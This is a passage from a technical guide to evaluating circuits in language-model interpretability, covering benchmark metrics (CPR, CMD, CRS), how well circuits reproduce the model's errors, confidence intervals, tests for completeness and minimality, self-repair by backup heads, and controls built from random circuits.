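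Most search methods rank all the edges and leave the researcher to decide how many to keep. The score at one size is a poor measure of the whole ranking, so the *MIB* benchmark (2025) evaluates circuits of many sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used in a competition built on MIB. Entrants submit either a ranking of the edges or a set of circuits that keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model, where a node counts as all of its outgoing edges. The benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with values from a fixed corrupted prompt, computes $F$ from the logit difference, and summarises the curve of $F$ against circuit size in two ways.

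The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If $s_j$ is the share of edges kept and $F_j$ the score at that size, then in the version that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses, with the full model added as the largest size,

$$\text{CPR} = \sum_j (s_{j+1} - s_j)\,\frac{F_j + F_{j+1}}{2}, \qquad \text{CMD} = \sum_j (s_{j+1} - s_j)\,\frac{|1 - F_j| + |1 - F_{j+1}|}{2}$$

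Overshoot, where the circuit scores higher on the task than the full model, improves CPR but worsens CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding circuits that perform the task well, and CMD for explaining the algorithm the model uses, including undesirable behaviour. A sufficiency claim is about matching the model, so CMD is the relevant metric.

The table shows the best results on the competition's private test set. MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC consists of school science questions. The best CMD and the best CPR often come from different methods.

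| Task and model | CMD, random ranking | Best CMD | Best CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.01 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.03 | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.87 |
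| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores from three variants of edge attribution patching and from Edge Pruning, and obtained several of the best CPR scores. Their average CPR on the three task and model pairs they entered was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG alone. Both methods had an average CMD of 0.03, so CMD barely separates the leading methods on these tasks.

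An average CPR of 1.83 and an average CMD of 0.03 can't describe the same circuits. If a curve's average height (CPR) is 1.83, the area between it and 1 (CMD) is at least 0.83. The likely explanation is that one ranking can produce two sets of circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* notes that MIB distinguishes components that improve performance from components that affect it at all, even harmfully. Keeping only the helpful edges gives a high CPR, while keeping the influential edges, whether helpful or harmful, gives a low CMD.

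CMD also has the weakness of giving small circuits almost no weight. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, where nearly any ranking does well. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.019 + 0.015 = 0.034, close to the best scores in the table, even though it fails at the sizes that would make a circuit informative.

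*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes the circuit recognition score (CRS) to fix this. CRS averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so circuits between 0.1% and 1% of the model get about a third of the weight instead of less than 1%. It also caps each $F$ at 1. In the paper's example from subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, the choice of summary metric changes which of two rankings comes out ahead. One ranking recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other scores zero until the circuit reaches about 1% of the model and then overshoots. The late ranking scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and narrowly better on CMD (0.05 to 0.06), but the early one scores better on CRS (0.76 to 0.59). However, because of the cap, CRS does not penalise overshoot. For a sufficiency claim, a version of CMD on a logarithmic scale might be better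 than any of the three.

Overshoot has become a bigger problem as search methods have improved. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a learned ranking method, MAttr, and reports CPR scores of roughly 4 to 8 on eight tasks where a random ranking gets about 0.26. These circuits prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with their own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve MIB task and model pairs. MAttr did better on CPR and CRS, but its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner (calculated from the reported sums of 1 − CMD, which were 1.0 and 9.1). These circuits consist of nodes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the table. Arora and colleagues also tested attribution methods on MIB, and RelP, which they used to rank neurons, did best. It computes its scores in a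 single backward pass by treating the model's nonlinear operations as linear.

### Agreement on the model's mistakes

All the scores so far can be close to perfect for a circuit that gets the right answer when the full model gets it wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a September 2026 study, measured how often this happens. It divides the test prompts into those the full model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, and computes agreement separately on each:

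$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and $\hat{y}_M$ and $\hat{y}_C$ are the answers of the full model and the circuit. To count as agreeing on an error, the circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model. On IOI this is always true when both are wrong, because there are only two names to choose from.

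The study covers IOI in GPT-2 small, Docstring in a four-layer attention-only model, and six MIB settings: the easy and challenge versions of ARC in several models, and subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers left out Greater-Than, where earlier work reported no errors by the model, and two MIB tasks with only seven and five errors in their test sets. Errors are also rare on IOI, with 884 in 100,000 test prompts. The researchers scored the circuits on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 correct prompts, then weighted the results to match the original proportions. These are the IOI results:

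| Circuit | Ablation | $F$ | Correct choices reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
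| | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduce 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all minimised the KL divergence from the full model, including on examples it gets wrong, so the gap does not come from optimising for correct answers. The two circuits with the highest $F$ also reproduce the fewest errors, as expected if they leave out components that work against the correct answer.

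Overall agreement hides the problem. The 26-head circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on about 98.8% of all prompts under mean ablation, which sounds excellent. But a program that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1%. (The circuit is in fact slightly more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain.)

The gap is smaller in other settings, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean that the circuit matches the model better. Switching the hand-found Docstring circuit from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because agreement on correct prompts dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%. The EAP-IG circuit for Docstring is a real exception. Under mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct choices. Its $F$ was only 0.651, compared with 1.017 for the hand-found circuit, yet it agreed with the model on about 67% of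 all prompts, compared with 62% for the hand-found circuit. Choosing between the two by $F$ would therefore favour the circuit that matches the model's answers less often.

The gap may arise because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a prompt the model answered correctly and on which its preference was equally strong to within 0.1 logits. On ARC, this explained much of the gap. For a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges, agreement on correctly answered prompts from the challenge set fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% on errors. On the easy set, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for Gemma circuits with 5–20% of the edges. On IOI, matching made little difference to the 26-head circuit, which still reproduced 94.9% of matched correct choices and 14.8% of errors under mean ablation.

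Circuits can reproduce errors less reliably than correct choices even when the search data contains many errors. Errors made up 38.4% of the prompts used to find Gemma's circuits on the ARC challenge set, but a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of correct choices and only 54.4% of errors. The CMD for this setting was 0.055, which would normally pass as a good score. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised error reproduction from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

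Adding components worked much better. The researchers started with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular token position. Their search rewarded reproducing the model's errors and penalised added size and any sizeable loss of agreement on prompts the model got right. They selected 63 additions and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error reproduction rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on prompts the model got right fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

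Two controls suggest that the choice of additions matters. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17–41% of errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, far enough to lower agreement on correct prompts as much as the additions did, reproduced only 20.4%. The additions also raised error reproduction under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

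Some of the newly reproduced errors depend on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors. In 68 of these cases, the change depended on the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. The original circuit contains those heads but cuts off some of their usual input. So the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described seems to be involved in the errors too, but the original circuit lacks the context that sometimes causes it to fail.

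How much this matters depends on the claim. The 26 heads may well be sufficient for choosing the right name when GPT-2 small does so, but they are not sufficient for its choices in general. Covering most of its errors takes more than three times as many head-position pairs. Studies that discard the prompts the model gets wrong, as both arithmetic studies did, cannot show whether the circuit would reproduce the errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends reporting the two agreement rates separately at every circuit size, with the number of prompts used to calculate each.

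### Pass marks

Researchers often need a cut-off, for example to choose the smallest acceptable circuit. Hanna and colleagues used 85% of the full model's performance. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* picked the smallest EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits with $F \geq 0.85$ on validation prompts under resampling. Neither cut-off is based on a theory of how faithful a circuit has to be, and it is hard to see where such a theory would come from.

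A universal pass mark would also give inconsistent results. With a mark of 0.85, the 26-head IOI circuit passes under mean ablation (0.956) and optimal ablation (0.906) but fails under resampling (0.644). If the mark set only a lower limit, the Edge Pruning circuit that scored 1.486 would pass. Requiring a score close to 1 would exclude that result, but the same circuit would still pass under resampling, where it scores 1.002 and reproduces only 17.6% of errors.

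A pass mark is easier to defend when it follows from the circuit's purpose. Someone who wants to know which heads move a name to the output may accept an $F$ of 0.85. Someone who wants to explain why a model makes a particular kind of mistake needs a high $A_{\text{err}}$, and $F$ is nearly irrelevant. Either way, the researcher should set the mark before the test, for a stated ablation and circuit size, and give it an upper limit as well as a lower one, say 0.85 to 1.15.

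### Attaching an interval

A score of 0.87 from 100 prompts might have been 0.80 or 0.94 on another 100. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is a paired bootstrap:

1. For each test prompt, store the scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit. If there are several replacement prompts for each test prompt, average over them first.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, keeping each prompt's three scores together.
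3. Recompute $F$ as a ratio of means.
4. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The model's and circuit's scores on each prompt should be drawn together because a prompt that is easy for the model is usually easy for the circuit too. Drawing them separately would ignore this and usually make the interval too wide. To compare two circuits, the researcher should draw the same prompts for both and compute an interval for the difference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used 10,000 such draws for its agreement gaps, drawing separately within each group of prompts to keep the proportion of rare errors the same. The gap for the 26-head IOI circuit under mean ablation was 84.3 points, with an interval from 82.0 to 86.6.

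A formula gives a quick approximation. Let $c_i$ and $f_i$ be the circuit's and the full model's scores on prompt $i$, each minus the empty circuit's. The standard error of $F$ over $n$ prompts is then roughly

$$\text{SE}(F) \approx \frac{\text{sd}(c_i - F f_i)}{\bar{f}\,\sqrt{n}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across prompts and $\bar{f}$ the average of the $f_i$. As an illustration, let $F$ be 0.87, $\bar{f}$ 3.5 logits and the standard deviation 1.5. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.95. With 1,000 prompts it runs from 0.84 to 0.90, which still isn't narrow enough to show that the circuit is above a pass mark of 0.85. The formula also shows that the interval widens as $\bar{f}$ gets smaller, so $F$ is unreliable for behaviours where the full model barely beats the empty circuit.

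An interval for the average does not measure how much the results vary between prompts. With enough prompts, the interval can be very narrow even if the circuit overshoots on half of them and fails on the rest.

For error reproduction, the relevant sample size is the number of errors. The 75.1% for the extended IOI circuit comes from a test of 26,000 prompts that produced only 225 errors, so its 95% interval is about 69% to 81%. With seven errors, as in one of the excluded MIB tasks, a single prompt would change the result by 14 percentage points.

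## Testing for missing and superfluous components

A circuit can score well on a sufficiency test while leaving out components that do the same job, or while including components that do nothing. The toy model from the section on ablation has an example of a missing component. On a clean prompt the model outputs 2.5, and its component D is a backup that outputs 2 only if A's output falls below 1. The earlier tests ablated everything except A. In the runs below, the researcher ablates only A:

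| Ablation of A | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Resample | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

With zero ablation, D takes over and the output stays at 2.5. So A is sufficient, at least to the 80% it scored earlier under zero ablation, but it is not necessary. Mean ablation sets A to 1, which isn't low enough to wake D. The output falls to 1.5, and A looks necessary. (If the average came only from corrupted prompts, as it did in the IOI experiments, it would be 0 and D would wake.)

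A sufficiency test can't show whether D belongs in the circuit. D outputs 0 whenever A works, so the circuits {A} and {A, D} give the same output under all three ablations.

### Completeness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it still matches the full model after a researcher removes the same components from both. For a circuit $C$, a full model $M$ and a subset $K$ of the circuit's components, the incompleteness score is

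$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference. The score should be small for every possible $K$. When $K$ is empty, it is just the gap between the circuit and the full model, which is 0.46 logits for the IOI circuit.

In the toy model, if the circuit is {A} and we zero-ablate A in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit has no components left and outputs 0, while the full model still outputs 2.5 because of D. Adding D to the circuit reduces the largest gap between their outputs from 2.5 to 0.5, the combined contribution of B and C.

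The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. They removed ten random subsets, then each class of heads in turn, such as all the name movers. They also ran a greedy search that built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

The gaps were small for the random subsets and the whole classes, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the full model's logit difference. One set it found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The others also mix heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from these sets what the circuit is missing.

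For comparison, "Interpretability in the Wild" tested a "naive" circuit that leaves out half of the 26 heads, including all the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so a sufficiency test alone would favor the naive circuit. Removing the same random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the naive circuit and the full model showed that the circuit was incomplete, because the model then did much better. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so it is a hard test to pass but doesn't distinguish a fairly complete circuit from a clearly incomplete one.

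Redundancy also allows very different circuits to pass the same sufficiency test. Chen and colleagues, who found two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common, prove a version of this for accuracy. They assume that the model is approximately linear near each prompt, and that two sets of edges with little overlap contribute equally to every logit, to within $\delta$. If the right answer leads by a margin $\gamma$ and $\delta < \gamma/2$, swapping one set for the other can't change the top answer, because each logit changes by less than half the margin. The theorem assumes that the redundant sets exist, so experiments are needed to show that real models contain them.

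### Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest

Many researchers now use the necessity test as a simpler test of completeness, ablating the whole circuit and checking that the behaviour collapses. This is the special case of Wang and colleagues' test where $K$ is the entire circuit, and it needs only one extra forward pass per prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test because a small sample of subsets may give an unreliable estimate.

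The simpler test can miss a backup that relies on other parts of the circuit. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small probably need the S-inhibition heads to steer them away from the repeated name, just as the regular name movers do. Ablating the whole naive circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, so the backups can't distinguish the names, the behaviour collapses, and the naive circuit looks complete. Removing only the name movers would reveal the backups. The test also gets easier to pass as the circuit grows, since ablating more of the model generally does more damage.

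Another option is to search again after removing the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, deleted its edges from the graph, and reran EAP-IG on the rest. The circuits found by the second search had a faithfulness close to zero. This is reasonable evidence against a compact, independent backup. As the researchers acknowledge, there might still be a backup that is spread over many edges or that can only be found with a different objective or different prompts. Deleting the whole circuit may also have removed early edges that any backup would need.

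### Minimality

A circuit is minimal if every component in it does something. Testing this by dropping each component in turn and seeing whether the score changes would wrongly discard backups. In the toy circuit {A, D}, for example, dropping D doesn't change the score as long as A is there.

Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove other components first. A component $v$ passes if there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

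$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With A removed by zero ablation, dropping D takes the circuit's output from 2 to 0, so D passes. If someone pads the circuit with B and tests it by resampling, B scores zero for every $K$, because its replacement value is the same as its real one.

The IOI heads pass this test by very different margins. These are some of the results, in logits:

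| Head | Class | Removed first | Before dropping the head | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The other duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 5.9 | Induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.33 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | The other S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | All other name mover and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

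All 26 heads have an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Head 11.9 barely meets this threshold, with an effect of 0.04 logits out of 3.56. Head 9.6 passes even though dropping it raises the logit difference, because the score is the absolute value of the change.

The scores also depend on the order of removal. To score six of the backups, Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and then the backups one after another. Removing the first backup, 10.10, lowered the logit difference by 0.23, and removing the fifth, 11.2, lowered it by 0.42. A different order could well give different values, so these numbers don't rank the heads by importance.

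Searching more subsets makes the completeness test harder to pass, because one bad subset is enough to fail it, but makes the minimality test easier, because one good subset is enough to pass. Each IOI head has about 34 million possible choices of $K$, and with a threshold as low as 1%, some of them might produce a large enough effect by chance. A report of minimality should therefore give the $K$ used for each component and the effect measured on prompts not used to choose it. The statistical tests in the next section can help decide whether a small effect is real.

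### Backup heads and self-repair

In the best-known case of self-repair, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts and found a drop of 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The eight backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

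The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the name movers were ablated, so, unlike D, they were not fully dormant. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that backup and negative heads repair the damage in different ways. Normally, the name movers' output makes the backups attend less to the right name and the negative heads attend more to it. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects. The backups then add more to the right name's logit, and the negative heads subtract less. *Copy Suppression* measures the share of the repair due to a component $c$ as

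$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are direct effects on the output before and after the ablation, and the sum runs over all components downstream of the name movers. A circuit that included the backups but not the negative heads would therefore miss part of the repair.

Dropout may encourage self-repair, but it can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair might come from dropout because a model trained with random outputs set to zero has to work with parts missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

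Self-repair also occurs outside artificial tasks, on ordinary pretraining text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads by resampling and measured the response on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many later layers of several models showed self-repair. The amount varied between heads, and the researchers describe the process as imperfect and noisy. A small drop after ablating one head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

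Gong and colleagues use this behaviour to find missing components. The researcher first ablates a known set $S$, such as the name movers. For every other head $u$, the method then measures how much more the head matters once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z$ is the model's logits with the subscripted set ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in logits, giving more weight to likely tokens. In the toy model, ablating D has no effect while A is present but lowers the output by 2 once A is zero-ablated. Ablating B lowers the output by 1 in both cases. Ranking components by how much their effect grows when A is ablated therefore picks out D but not B.

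On IOI, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score computed from the unablated model reached only 67%, which makes sense because a fully dormant backup looks like an irrelevant head until something else fails. As a control, Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. The ranking then fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so it depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

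Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, while adding random heads raised it to 0.50. The documented circuit's incompleteness was 0.30. This test is narrower than Wang and colleagues' because it removed only one subset, the name movers, which was also used to choose the additions. The evidence outside IOI is weaker. In eight other models, the method's choice of additional induction heads beat a random choice every time, but it beat adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

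### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues explain missing components by comparing parts of a circuit to logic gates. In each gate, two components send their outputs to a third, the receiver. The receiver needs both inputs in an AND gate, either input is enough in an OR gate, and each input adds its own contribution in an ADDER gate.

Whether a search finds an edge depends on the gate and on the direction of patching. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising does the reverse.

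| Gate | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the gate, so the edge looks important | Does nothing, because the other input is still corrupted |
| OR | Does nothing, because the other input still works | Restores the gate, so the edge looks important |
| ADDER | Removes part of the output | Restores part of the output |

Most search methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. A method that scores edges one at a time, such as EAP, misses both edges of an OR gate, while ACDC and Edge Pruning tend to keep only one. A circuit with only one branch of every OR gate can still be fully sufficient, and the size penalty favors dropping the other branch.

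Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges found only with noising belong to AND gates, edges found only with denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found with both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches should return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, some ADDER edges will appear in only the larger result and be mistaken for AND or OR edges.

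They tried this with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small. At equal size, ablating the combined circuits damaged the model more than ablating circuits found by noising alone, while faithfulness was about the same. The results also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges on IOI, pairs of Edge Pruning circuits differed in about 90 fewer edges on average when the search used both directions. In the IOI circuit that ACDC found, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, and the inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions, as expected if OR gates are backups.

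But the method would not find every backup. In the toy model, A and D look like an OR gate, since either can supply the signal. Yet D outputs 0 on both an ordinary clean prompt and a corrupted one, so copying its output from either run into the other changes nothing. Denoising finds an OR branch only if the branch is active in the clean run. To find a dormant backup, the researcher has to ablate the main component first, as Gong and colleagues do.

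### Models trained to have small circuits

Testing for missing components should be easier in a model whose behaviours depend on few parts. *Sparse Transformer* describes such a model, a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. The researchers looked for circuits that, with all other neurons set to zero, give the predicted word at least 95% of the probability the full model gives it. They found such a circuit for 15 of 16 prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

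They then set the circuit's neurons to zero and left the others running. For some prompts, most of the probability remained:

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Share of probability with only the circuit | Share with the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mirror" | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| "day" | 12 | 0.954 | 0.149 |
| "table" | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |

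Three neurons are sufficient for the model to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but they are hardly necessary, since even ablating a 20-neuron circuit leaves 62.5% of the probability. The researchers attribute such results to redundant pathways. For 6 of the 15 sufficient circuits, ablating the circuit leaves more than a fifth of the probability. On another prompt, ablating 18 neurons removes most of the probability of "paper", but no circuit of up to 50 neurons reaches 95%.

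These circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the score does not subtract the model's performance with no neurons. The attention heads and embeddings may therefore account for part of the score, especially when three neurons appear to be enough.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they pruned the models to the smallest circuit that reached a set loss. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuits, and separately the circuits themselves, indicated that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

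Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, spending about a day on each, and removed by hand the nodes with a negligible effect that automatic pruning had left. In a few cases they also removed redundant nodes and scaled up others to compensate. This makes the circuit easier to read, but the result is no longer just the original model with parts ablated, so a report should list any such changes and give the circuit's score before them.

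One of the circuits measures how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole context. If the full model uses the same mechanism, a very long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The unpruned model did start closing nested lists with too few brackets as they got longer. This is better evidence that the model uses the mechanism than a sufficiency score alone. Gao and colleagues still regard mean ablation as an imperfect measure and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

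Circuits from this pruning method can leave out important steps. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* applied it to a model choosing "he" or "she" after a name. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the nodes that control where the head attends, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still got the right answer because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.

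In a related task, a node indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. When pruning used two names of opposite genders, many of the resulting circuits failed on two names of the same gender, although the full model usually succeeded. Pruning could even find about 30 nodes that produced "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, which the model does not normally do.

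Some of the missing nodes may each contribute a little. Ablation shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes can have the effect that many have in the full model. When the researcher fixed the normalisation at its values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Most of these experiments used zero ablation, and the researcher thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. One quick check is to record each retained node's activation in the circuit and in the full model, and see whether it responds to the same inputs in both.

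### Wording a result when only sufficiency has been shown

A researcher who has only ablated the complement can say that the circuit is able to produce the behaviour under that ablation. "The model uses these heads" and "these heads are responsible for the behaviour" both say more than that. Even "the IOI circuit" suggests that there is only one, so "a sufficient circuit for IOI" is safer. Further tests support further claims:

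| Experiment | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit and leave the rest | The model needs at least some of these components |
| Remove the same subsets from the circuit and the full model | No components appear to be missing under these removals, and the largest gap was this size |
| Drop each component after removing a stated set | Each component has at least this much effect once those others are gone |

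If Wang and colleagues had run only the sufficiency test, the full statement of their claim, given at the end of the section on specifying the circuit, would need one more sentence:

The experiment does not test whether GPT-2 small needs these 26 heads, whether other heads can do the same job, or whether all 26 contribute.

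## Comparing the circuit with random and rival circuits

A faithfulness of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits of the same size would score. If most of them score 0.1, the candidate probably contains something special, but it may not if many score 0.8.

### Random circuits

The simplest control is a random set of as many edges as the candidate has, but it is easy to beat. If someone picks 1% of GPT-2 small's edges at random, there is a one-in-five chance that none of them leads into the output, and the result then behaves exactly like the empty circuit. Even a connected set usually lacks something that every working circuit needs, such as the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP in Hanna and colleagues' subject–verb agreement task. 99% of such random sets would omit that edge and fail whatever else they contain, so a mediocre candidate that includes it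 would beat nearly all of them.

These controls are harder to beat:

| Control | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Random paths | Pick random routes from the input embedding to the output, adding them until the circuit has the right number of edges |
| Layer-matched components | Replace each head or neuron in the circuit with a random one from the same layer |
| Rewired edges | For each edge that starts at a head, keep the receiving component and replace the sender with a random head from the same layer |
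| Edited circuit | Remove some of the circuit's edges and add the same number from outside it |

Rewiring preserves the number of edges into each component. It also leaves the edge from the embedding to the first MLP in place, because it swaps only heads.

A random circuit is also at a disadvantage because nobody selected it. A search may try thousands of circuits and keep the best, so even a useless search would return something better than an average random circuit. A fairer control repeats the selection step. If the search tried 5,000 circuits, the researcher can draw 5,000 random ones, keep the one that scores best on the search prompts, and score it on the test prompts. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores to compare with the candidate's score on the test prompts.

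Two comparisons by Li and colleagues in Pythia-410M show why selection matters. On their symbol-counting prompts, ablating the selected heads removed 65.5–91.6% of the effect of the counts, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2–7%. But for three of the four symbol orderings, they evaluated the heads on the same inputs they had used to select them. They also took eight heads selected on symbolic prompts and ablated them in a new task, where the model reads sixteen short reports and judges which of two states has more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. This smaller effect is the more convincing one, because the selection never used that task. (Both experiments test necessity.)

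### Running the search where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that appeared to track the people's emotions. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs a similar check. It lists circuit discovery among the methods that can return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

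The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Some probes were trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT, an older language model, and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on every layer of the real model easily beat random guessing, but none were significantly better than the probes on the random copies. Most of the information they needed was already in the words and survived the random layers. For probes trained to identify parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

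The same method works for circuits:

1. Run the search and the sufficiency test on the real model, and record the score $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Make a null model, for example by replacing the weights with random ones.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline on it, including the choice of threshold and circuit size, and record the score $T_b$.
4. Repeat this for $B$ null models and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

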